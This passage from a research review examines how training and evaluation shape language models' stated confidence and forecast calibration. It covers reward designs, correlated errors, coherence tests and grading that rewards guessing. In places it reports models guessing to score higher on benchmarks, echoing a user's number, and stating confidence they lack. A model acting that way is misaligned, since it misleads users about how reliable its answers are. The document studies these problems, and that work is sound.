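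The training may have been too weak. Before it began, Sahoo tried three prompts with planted errors, and the model corrected two of them. The result also concerns the probabilities of the answer letters on ordinary test questions, so it doesn't show how a user's opinion affects the probability a model states. The model Sahoo calls the base model also seems to have been tuned before the experiment.

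Models can also repeat a number from the prompt without any preference tuning, as the base model in Cataneo's experiment did.

### Do shared errors mean shared opinions?

If models repeat the same conventional opinion, they should make the same mistakes. Spiro (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

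But forecasters with completely separate evidence can have errors that are just as strongly correlated. If two forecasters give 70% to an event that doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7, whatever evidence they used. For two calibrated forecasters with equal Brier scores and independent evidence, the correlation between their errors is

their Brier score / the Brier score for always stating the base rate.

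In the earlier example, two forecasters each get a separate clue that is right 70% of the time. Each has a Brier score of 0.21, and the base rate scores 0.25, so the correlation between their errors is 0.21/0.25, or 0.84, even though they share no evidence. Spiro's three models had an average Brier score of about 0.175. If between 35% and 50% of the questions resolved "yes", calibrated forecasters with that score and separate evidence would have an error correlation between 0.70 and 0.77. This is only a rough comparison because the models weren't perfectly calibrated, but a correlation of 0.77 is not in itself a sign of shared opinion.

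Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by looking only at multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models came from the same company.

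Even here, random choice may be the wrong comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether agreement is excessive depends on how much one would expect, which in turn depends on features of the questions, such as their difficulty. Suppose three quarters of the models that miss a question choose the same wrong option, and the rest split evenly between the other two wrong options. Any two of these models, choosing independently, would then agree 59% of the time. Popular wrong options could also help explain why accurate models agree more, since the questions they still get wrong may be the ones where the available text is most misleading.

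### Shared text or shared tuning?

Base models trained on much the same text should learn similar opinions before tuning. Suppose two base models from different companies each predict 70% of the time that an incumbent will win an election. Their answers will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If tuning raises both to 94.5%, as in the theoretical example, they will agree about 90% of the time, even though tuning has added no new opinion.

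*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found evidence for this in open-ended writing by comparing the answers of four open models after each stage of post-training. Repeated answers to the same prompt were already very similar after instruction tuning, and preference tuning made them only slightly more similar. Base models also gave similar answers when the prompt opened like a helpful assistant's reply. With that opening, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, and two other base models usually called time a thief. Their metaphors varied more without it.

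That result complicates comparisons such as the one in *The Alignment Tax* (2026). Ten answers to a question fell into an average of 9.3 distinct groups for the base Qwen3-14B and 3.6 for the tuned version. The paper attributes the difference to tuning, but some of it may come from how each version responds to a prompt. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

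*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of preference tuning itself. Begin and colleagues used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. Tülu 3's preference tuning used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They ran each copy repeatedly on pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and measured how often the runs made the same mistakes.

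| Tülu 3 model | Error correlation before preference tuning | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |

Ten runs of the smaller model were equivalent to about 1.7 independent forecasters before preference tuning and 1.2 after it, by the formula that Begin and colleagues use for correlated forecasters. Averaging several runs is therefore noticeably less useful with the tuned model.

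But these are repeated runs of one model, and a model that always gives the same answer will repeat its own mistakes whether or not anyone else makes them. The result confirms that preference tuning narrows a model's answers, but it doesn't show that tuning moves them toward the consensus. Begin and colleagues also compared four tuned models from different companies, whose errors had a correlation of 0.40, but they did not measure how similar those models were before tuning. The Llama model in their main experiments usually stated confidence between 90% and 100%, so narrow answers did not come with hedging.

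*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models predicted people's behavior better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison. One might expect the reverse if tuning pulled models toward average public opinion. The result doesn't rule out substitution, because predicting how people behave requires reproducing their variety as well as their average. Still, tuning may favor the opinions of a typical assistant more than those of the public.

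Training on a crowd's opinion can also be useful. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, 2026) trained a small model to correct other models' forecasts, using both outcomes and human forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket. Adding the human forecasts helped it separate events that happened from events that didn't. A crowd's forecast of 70% gives some information about how likely an event was, beyond whether it happened.

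Only two studies, Begin et al. and Fortier et al., compared models immediately before and after preference tuning, and neither measured stated probabilities for future events. A direct test would combine each version's forecasts with market prices it had not seen. If preference tuning makes models repeat the crowd instead of reporting their own evidence, the weight on the model's forecasts that makes the combination most accurate should fall after tuning.

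## Training experiments: rewarding models for accurate probabilities

Extremizing and similar corrections change a model's forecasts after it has written them. Researchers have also tried to change the model itself by including the accuracy of its stated probabilities in the training reward. These experiments are relevant to the hedging claim because they show which faults a reward can create and which ones a better reward removes.

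### Rewards that ignore the stated number

Training on checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the reward does not depend on the stated probability. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6 whether it adds "60% sure" or "100% sure", and guessing when it doesn't have the answer does not lower its reward.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, this way on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They rewarded only the answer. When they later asked the model for its confidence too, it was right 63% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an area under the curve of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that wrote "100%" after every answer would get exactly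 these figures. The model was never preference-tuned, and its confidence had probably averaged about 93% before this training, so it was already very overconfident.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-8B, a model Alibaba had already post-trained, on maths problems, rewarding it according to whether its answers were right. The average probability the model gave its own replies rose from 0.88 to above 0.98 on one set of competition problems. Across five sets, a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Ma and colleagues conclude that the training damaged calibration.

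That conclusion depends on the measure. The ordinary ECE of the same probabilities fell from 0.31 to 0.25, because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. The overconfidence measure is supposed to be the part of ECE that comes from overconfident bins, so it should never exceed ECE. It does, so Ma and colleagues probably averaged it over the overconfident predictions alone. In that case, it would show only that the model was further off where it was overconfident, not that its calibration was worse overall.

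A third experiment, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, helps explain the pattern. This table gives accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence before and after right-or-wrong training:

| Experiment | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA, as in training | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 |
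| Damani and colleagues | Six other datasets | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 |
| Ma and colleagues | Maths, as in training | 46% → 57% | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Wang and colleagues | Maths, as in training | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight general datasets | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.52 |

ECE fell on the kind of question the model was trained on, because its accuracy rose to match its confidence. On other questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose. Right-or-wrong training therefore seems to make models more confident on all questions but more accurate only on the kind they were trained on.

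### Adding the squared gap to the reward

Damani and colleagues call their alternative reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and calculates

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. This comparison within a group comes from a widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

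Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |

Stating the honest 60% gives the highest expected reward because the subtracted term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. With honest confidence, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p². That is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance and 0.04 for one with a 20% chance, so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right.

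The correctness term is essential because, if the reward were only the negative squared gap, the model could give an answer certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score of 0. The answer with an accurate 60% confidence would average −0.24. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score causes the same problem even with the correctness term included. The 60% answer would average 0.6 − 0.673, or about −0.07, while the wrong answer with 0% confidence would still get 0.

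On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03, compared with 0.37 after right-or-wrong training, with almost the same accuracy (62% and 63%). The Brier score improved from 0.37 to 0.21. Most of that gain came from lowering overall confidence, since a model with 62% accuracy that wrote "62%" every time would score 0.235. The rest came from better distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, and the area under the curve rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

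Damani and colleagues also tested whether the written analysis of uncertainty explained the improvement in calibration. Asking the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

RLCR was much less successful on the six other datasets, where its ECE was 0.21, about half the base model's 0.40 but still large. The RLCR model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

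### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that RLCR's two aims conflict. They show that in an overconfident model, a change that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), therefore trains the reasoning and answer tokens only on correctness and the confidence tokens only on calibration.

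DCPO also changes the target for the model's confidence. A single right or wrong answer is a noisy measure of how likely the model was to succeed, so the target combines that result with the share of right answers in the group of eight replies.

Averaged over five sets of maths problems, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. However, when Wang and colleagues trained the same model with each method, RLCR was slightly more accurate (65.3% to DCPO's 64.7%). RLCR's ECE was 0.14 on maths and 0.31 on other subjects, and DCPO's was 0.12 and 0.32. The conflict between the two aims may therefore not matter much in practice.

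DCPO's confidence reward also has a flaw, because it penalizes the absolute gap between stated confidence and the target instead of the squared gap. Suppose six of eight replies are right, and the target for each reply is the average of the group's accuracy (75%) and that reply's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). The target is then 87.5% for right replies and 37.5% for wrong ones. A model that can't distinguish right replies from wrong ones should state 75%, but stating 87.5% gives the smallest average gap. With a squared gap, 75% would be best.

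### Confidence that stays bunched

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for clustering, the tendency to give the same few probabilities regardless of the question. They sampled ten replies to each training question from each of three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies included a confidence below 50%. Most of the confidence values were one of a few high numbers, whether the answer was right or wrong.

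RLCR did not remove this bunching. As Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, its ECE fell but the area under the curve did not rise. The model mostly shifted between a few frequently used confidence values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

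The bunching persists because a model can learn only from the numbers it writes during training. Suppose it writes "95%" in 98 of 100 replies and "30%" in the other two, and its answer to some question has a 30% chance of being right. "30%" would earn a much higher reward, but if training samples eight replies, there is an 85% chance that none contains it, leaving nothing to compare with "95%". Because training pushes rare replies less than common ones, the average push toward "30%" is about one-thirteenth as strong as it would be if the model wrote the two numbers equally often.

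Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called CalibSFT, which teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 replies to each question and give each reply a target halfway between the question's success rate and the reply's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right replies get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target still equals the 60% success rate. Because 61% of these targets are exactly 0% or 100%, they select equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model then learns to imitate the confidence in all the selected examples, but the reasoning only in the correct ones.

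| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | ECE, other subjects | Area under curve, maths | Area under curve, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| DCPO only | 0.122 | 0.324 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.173 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

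CalibSFT also reduced ECE for the three other training methods that Wang and colleagues tried. It raised the area under the curve for all five methods, which extremizing could not have done.

These numbers bunched near the top of the scale, and this bunching made the models overconfident. The experiments used maths and general-knowledge questions, so they don't show whether forecasts of world events bunch around 60% or 70%. They also don't show which stage of training causes the bunching. Preference tuning may not be necessary for it, since Damani's base model already stated high confidence.

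### Learning from real events

In a yes-or-no forecast, the model gives only a probability. Because it gives no separate answer that it could deliberately get wrong, researchers can use any proper scoring rule as the reward, including the logarithmic score.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and was rewarded with the negative Brier score of its forecast. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, its Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 and its ECE from 0.089 to 0.062. OpenAI's o1 had a Brier score of 0.202 and an ECE of 0.093, and the market price had a Brier score of 0.151.

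The trained model's figures are based on seven combined forecasts per question, which probably helped a little. But another version, trained with a modified form of GRPO, scored 0.192 with an ECE of 0.054, apparently from single forecasts, so most of the gain came from training.

Standard GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Turtel and colleagues found that a model trained with this division put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. The share was 7.9% when they removed the division. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) also attributes overconfidence to this division, and reports that two methods without it stayed well calibrated.

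For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model writes one forecast of 80% and one of 100%. If the event happens, 100% scores better by 0.04. If it doesn't, 80% scores better by 0.36. On average, 80% scores better by 0.04, as it should under a proper scoring rule. Dividing by the spread makes every difference the same size, so all that matters is how often each forecast scores better, and 100% does so four times out of five. A proper scoring rule therefore encourages honest forecasts only if the training method preserves the size of the penalties.

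In a later study, *Future-as-Label*, much the same team (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) left out the division and used the logarithmic score. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news. On 293 Metaculus questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its ECE from 0.218 to 0.104. On 500 generated questions, its Brier score improved from 0.243 to 0.198 and its ECE from 0.173 to 0.060. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original model helped little, so reduced noise can't explain the gains.

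The original Qwen3-32B's logarithmic scores suggest that hedging was not its main problem. Its average penalty was 0.721 on the Metaculus questions and 0.717 on the generated ones, whereas always saying 50% gives 0.693. A forecaster who only hedges should average less than 0.693, because any forecast between 50% and the right probability has a lower expected penalty than 50%. Some of the model's forecasts must have been too extreme or on the wrong side of 50%.

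In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models to name an outcome as well as give its probability. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Rewarding accuracy alone harmed calibration. With only a reward equivalent to RLCR's, the model explored too little on hard questions, probably because the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer. Raising p from 5% to 10% then adds only 0.0075, compared with 0.05 under a right-or-wrong reward. With the two rewards combined, the 8-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger ones in both accuracy and calibration.

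However, training on outcomes doesn't guarantee good calibration. Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which Sarfati and colleagues studied, was trained on the same set of questions and was still badly overconfident at high probabilities.

### Preferences that follow the outcome

The team's first study, *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, is a useful test of the claim about preference tuning because it used preference tuning. Phi-4 and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 each wrote two different forecasts, with reasoning, for about 9,400 Polymarket questions. The researchers then trained each model on its pairs with direct preference optimization, treating the reply whose forecast was closer to the outcome as the preferred one. For example, if the event didn't happen, a forecast of 4% was preferred to one of 8%.

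On 2,300 later questions, Phi-4's Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.212 to 0.197. The researchers also trained control models on the same kind of pairs but assigned the preferences at random. DeepSeek-R1's score stayed at 0.212, and Phi-4's improved only to 0.214. So training on comparisons does not in itself make forecasts worse; the effect depends on which replies the comparisons favor. If tuning on human judgments causes hedging, that is probably because of what the raters like, not because the training uses comparisons.

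The forecasts also seem to have become bolder. The share of DeepSeek-R1's forecasts with a squared error below 0.05 rose from 23% to 33%, and the share with one above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. The original forecasts may have been too cautious, but the model may also have become better at interpreting the news. The study doesn't report calibration, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

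Ranking by closeness favors bold forecasts, as standard GRPO does, because it doesn't account for how much worse they are when they are wrong. Longer training could therefore make the model overconfident.

### What limits this kind of training

Waiting for forecasted events to happen is slow, so most researchers use past events that happened after the model's training data ends. They then have to keep the answers out of the questions and articles. When Chandak and colleagues skipped the step that removes leaked answers, training made their model worse at forecasting. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that instead trains on live questions and rewards the model once the outcomes are known.

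Outcomes are also noisy. When a die lands on six, a forecaster who correctly gave that a one-in-six chance looks worse than one who guessed 100%. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, therefore rewarded small models for matching Polymarket prices. This gives immediate and less noisy feedback, but it trains the model to substitute the crowd's opinion for its own. Levy reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the test measured how close the forecasts were to market prices, not how well they predicted events.

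Some of the gains may not require retraining the model. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends comparing this training with a separate calibrator given the same data and computing budget, since a simple correction might work as well. Damani and colleagues made a similar comparison by training a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and 0.24 on the other datasets, compared with 0.21 for RLCR.

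The trained models are also small, and their advantage over leading models can be slight. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained an open model on about 2,100 questions while it ran its own searches. The model's ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

These experiments also do not cover ordinary conversation. They score probabilities that models are explicitly asked to give, usually for a short answer or a yes-or-no event. Chandak and colleagues found that better calibration carried over to other standard tests, but people seeking advice about a job or an illness rarely ask for a probability. A model could give accurate probabilities on request and still write "this will almost certainly work" in its normal replies.

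Later training could also undo the improvement. Damani and colleagues found that one stage of training can damage an ability the model already had. When they briefly trained a model to imitate 500 worked examples before RLCR on maths, its accuracy on other subjects fell to 44%, compared with 51% for RLCR alone. None of these studies put a calibrated model through ordinary preference tuning afterwards. If the reward model gave higher scores to confident answers, or to cautious ones, the stated probabilities could shift again, so developers would need to measure calibration after the last stage of training.

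## What honest confidence reporting requires

Training can bring a model's stated probabilities closer to its success rate, but probabilities that are right on average can still mislead readers. One way to find out what an honest report needs is to pick a property that seems sufficient and look for a misleading report that has it.

### Calibrated or sincere, and still misleading

A forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, this forecaster says 30% every day, even when radar shows a storm arriving by morning and the evidence warrants 95%. People then get wet on days when the forecaster had enough evidence to warn them.

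Errors can also cancel out. If a model's forecasts are too low for politics and too high for sport, it may look calibrated overall, but someone who asks only about politics is still misled.

So an honest forecaster has to be calibrated and also use the evidence it has. For a share price, that can still mean a forecast close to 50%.

Sincerity means stating the probability one arrived at. A proper scoring rule rewards it, but a sincere forecaster can still have a bad estimate. The Metaculus bot that relied on the wrong value for Nvidia may have reported its 3% faithfully. Anyone who saw the $1.2 trillion figure next to the 3% could have found the mistake, which was impossible to detect from the 3% alone.

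It is also hard to tell from a number whether the model reported its actual estimate. When o3 lowered its forecast for the swimming record from 98% to 97%, it may have judged that unknown events made the record slightly less safe, which is a good reason, or it may have been hedging because 98% sounded reckless. A model may not even have a single estimate to report, since its answer probabilities change with the prompt and probes of its activations are sometimes more accurate than its stated confidence.

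### Forecasts that contradict each other

Coherence is easier to check because nobody has to wait for the outcome. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and so should those of any set of alternatives where exactly one must happen. A candidate's chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote can't exceed the chance of winning by at least 1%.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* tested GPT-5.1 on such relationships. For each ForecastBench question, another model wrote the opposite question, a set of alternatives where possible, and a chain of broader and narrower versions. GPT-5.1 forecast each one separately, using a news search. A small model trained for the purpose then read all the related forecasts, with GPT-5.1's reasoning for each, and revised them. The first two rows below are square roots of the average squared errors, so large errors count more.

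| Measure | GPT-5.1 | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Event and opposite: distance of the sum from 100% | 22 points | 7 points |
| Set of alternatives: distance of the sum from 100% | 47 points | 15 points |
| Narrower event rated likelier than a broader one: average excess | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |
| Brier score | 0.152 | 0.138 |

Suppose a model gives 70% to an event and 52% to its opposite. Exactly one of the two must happen, so the second reply implies a 48% chance of the event, which conflicts with the first. Whatever the model's probability is, at least one of the replies misreports it.

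GPT-5.1's inconsistency is partly excusable because it searched separately for each question. It may have found different articles, and each number may have been reasonable given those articles. Even so, the two numbers can't both be its probability given everything it found for both questions.

Checking whether a model's confidence in a statement and in its opposite adds up to 100% doesn't detect hedging, because a model that turns 90% and 10% into 70% and 30% still gets a sum of 100%. With three or more alternatives, hedging does raise the total, as in the multiple-choice tests. A lean toward "yes" also raises it, but that lean would push the sum for a statement and its opposite above 100% too.

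Extremizing each forecast separately can cause the reverse problem. With a factor of √3, coherent forecasts of 50%, 30% and 20% become 50%, 19% and 8%, which add up to only 77%. In the GPT-5.1 test, extremizing increased the measured error in such sums by 28%.

Making forecasts coherent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes these forecasts coherent is to set both to 45%. If the correct probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it worse.

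The same paper found that making GPT-5.1's forecasts coherent with the smallest possible adjustment improved the Brier score by 2.8%, compared with 9.3% for the trained model. The trained model's gain fell to 2.7% without GPT-5.1's written reasoning. An untrained model's revisions made the forecasts perfectly coherent but 4% less accurate. A contradiction between forecasts is therefore most useful as a reason to look at the evidence again.

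### Betting against a model

Incoherent forecasts can lead to a guaranteed loss. If each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 when the event happens, a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance and its opposite a 52% chance would pay $1.22 for the two tickets and get back exactly $1. Whoever sells both tickets gains 22 cents whatever happens, and a set of bets with a guaranteed gain is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts allows no Dutch book exactly when the forecasts are coherent.

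In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used this theorem to test 15 models on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. They gave the models 60 days of returns and asked, in separate conversations, about 14 possible events the next day, such as a return within a certain range. A program found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. That profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent. In the example with two tickets, the profit is 11 cents, and lowering each forecast by 11 points makes them coherent.

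In one case the model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. Suppose a ticket on each of these pays $1 if it happens and is priced at the model's probability. Buying the first two tickets and selling the third guarantees a profit of 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar of the three tickets' face value. The model was given the same returns each time, so different evidence can't explain the inconsistency.

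The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, although the more coherent models were usually also more accurate. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because, as Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

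With GPT-OSS-120B, asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated the incoherence, and asking about an event together with its opposite reduced it. Averaging five replies helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. Adding a note where the user admits to knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling of about 70% caused one of the largest increases in incoherence. These results concern one model and one kind of question, but they are a good reason to keep one's own guess out of the prompt.

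### Who should combine the evidence

Someone who doesn't know that a model copied its forecast from a market price may count the market's evidence twice. Forecasters cause a similar problem when they push their own reported probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

In the earlier example, three advisers have independent evidence that warrants 70% each and about 93% together. If they all report 70%, a reader can reach 93% by extremizing by a factor of 3. But if each adviser has read that groups are underconfident and extremizes by 3 before reporting, all three say 93%. A reader following the same advice then extremizes their average by 3 again and gets odds of about 2,050 to 1, or 99.95%.

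The reader has counted each adviser's evidence three times, as if there were nine advisers. The event fails to happen about one time in 14, but the reader expects this only one time in 2,050. The reader's expected penalty under the logarithmic score rises from 0.26 to 0.56.

If the reader knew that everyone had extremized by 3, averaging the log odds without extremizing further would give the right answer. But a report of 93% could also come from an adviser who had much stronger evidence and made no adjustment. The reader can't tell from the number which is the case, or whether the advisers all read the same article.

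A single forecaster should report its own probability and the evidence behind it, and leave pooling to whoever combines the reports, because only that person can see how much the evidence overlaps.

When the user sees only one number, there is a good case for reporting a pooled estimate. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to expect a rail strike next week won't consult two more models and combine the results. If the system ran ten searches that found different articles, only the system can combine them, and showing the user a cautious individual forecast would withhold information. The system should then give the pooled estimate and say that it is pooled.

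Developers may also know from past outcomes that a model's individual forecasts are too close to 50%. Correcting this is different from extremizing a forecast to account for evidence that other forecasters hold. If a model's 70% forecasts reliably come true 80% of the time, showing the user 80% makes the report more honest, as long as nobody applies the same correction again later.

### Putting a probability into words

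Most replies don't state confidence as a number. A model writes "probably" or "I believe", and the reader has to work out how much confidence that expresses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research finding that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound confident and double-check right ones that sound hesitant. They add that a model that hedges on every reply gives no useful signal either.

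*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a confidence phrase as a distribution of probabilities, because readers interpret it differently. Suppose a model's evidence warrants 75% confidence and it writes "likely". Half of its readers take that to mean 60% and half 90%. The average reading matches the evidence, but half of the readers who should act only above 80% will act when they shouldn't.

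One method rewrites an answer so that its wording matches its chance of being right. Researchers first collected hedging phrases from three leading models, put each phrase into a range of statements, and had language models rate how confident the results sounded. For a new answer, the system estimates how confident the wording sounds, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and finds phrases in the collection that express about the corrected level of confidence. Another model then rewrites the answer with those phrases. Across five models and three sets of questions, this improved calibration by up to 58% when the correction was based on the same kind of question as those being answered.

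Language models did the rating, so the result doesn't show that human readers would take the new phrases as intended. Yeh and colleagues also propose a measure of how much the truth would surprise readers. It gives more weight to phrases that readers agree about, so a vaguer phrase can score better whether the statement is right or wrong. For two phrases that both average 81%, their formula gives the one with strong agreement a penalty of about 2.1 if the statement is wrong and 0.12 if it is right, compared with about 0.94 and 0.08 for the one with wide disagreement. Their system doesn't favor vaguer phrases, because it looks for phrases with the same level of agreement as the original, but a model trained on the measure could learn to be vague.

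Putting a number next to a phrase like "likely" avoids most of the ambiguity. "Likely (about 75%)" is less elegant, but readers won't take it to mean 90%.

### When guessing pays

A model that can report its confidence honestly may still have learned not to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way.

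Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of the 40 right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 false answers. Developers who choose models and training methods by such scores will favor guessing. This should lead to overconfident answers rather than hedged ones, which fits the quiz studies better than it fits the claim about forecasts.

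Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75% a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the guessing model in the example would score −44 and the cautious one would still score 60.

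A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tested this on 4,326 factual questions with a simple safeguard that made a model abstain when two of its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer would have a reason to drop it. With a stated penalty of 1 point for errors, it raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models tested did worse without the safeguard than a model that always abstains.

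### Objections to stated thresholds

The most serious objection is that models don't follow the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on maths, medical and science questions, with the penalty for a wrong answer stated in the prompt. They almost never abstained, even when the penalty rose from 1 to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The four models in Kalai and colleagues' test did abstain more as the threshold rose, perhaps because the questions were about obscure facts, and it is easier for a model to recognise that it doesn't know a fact than that it can't solve a reasoning problem.

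*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows how researchers can mistake a model's response to wording for a response to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than 1 percentage point. Without that line, the higher threshold slightly reduced abstention.

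In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. Not knowing how likely they were to be right was therefore not their only problem.

Training can partly fix this. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trace an earlier failure to the same division in standard GRPO that encouraged overconfident forecasts. In this case, the division usually made a 9-point penalty affect training no more than a 1-point penalty. They removed it and reduced the largest penalties as training went on. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it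 answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but its accuracy still fell short of 90%.

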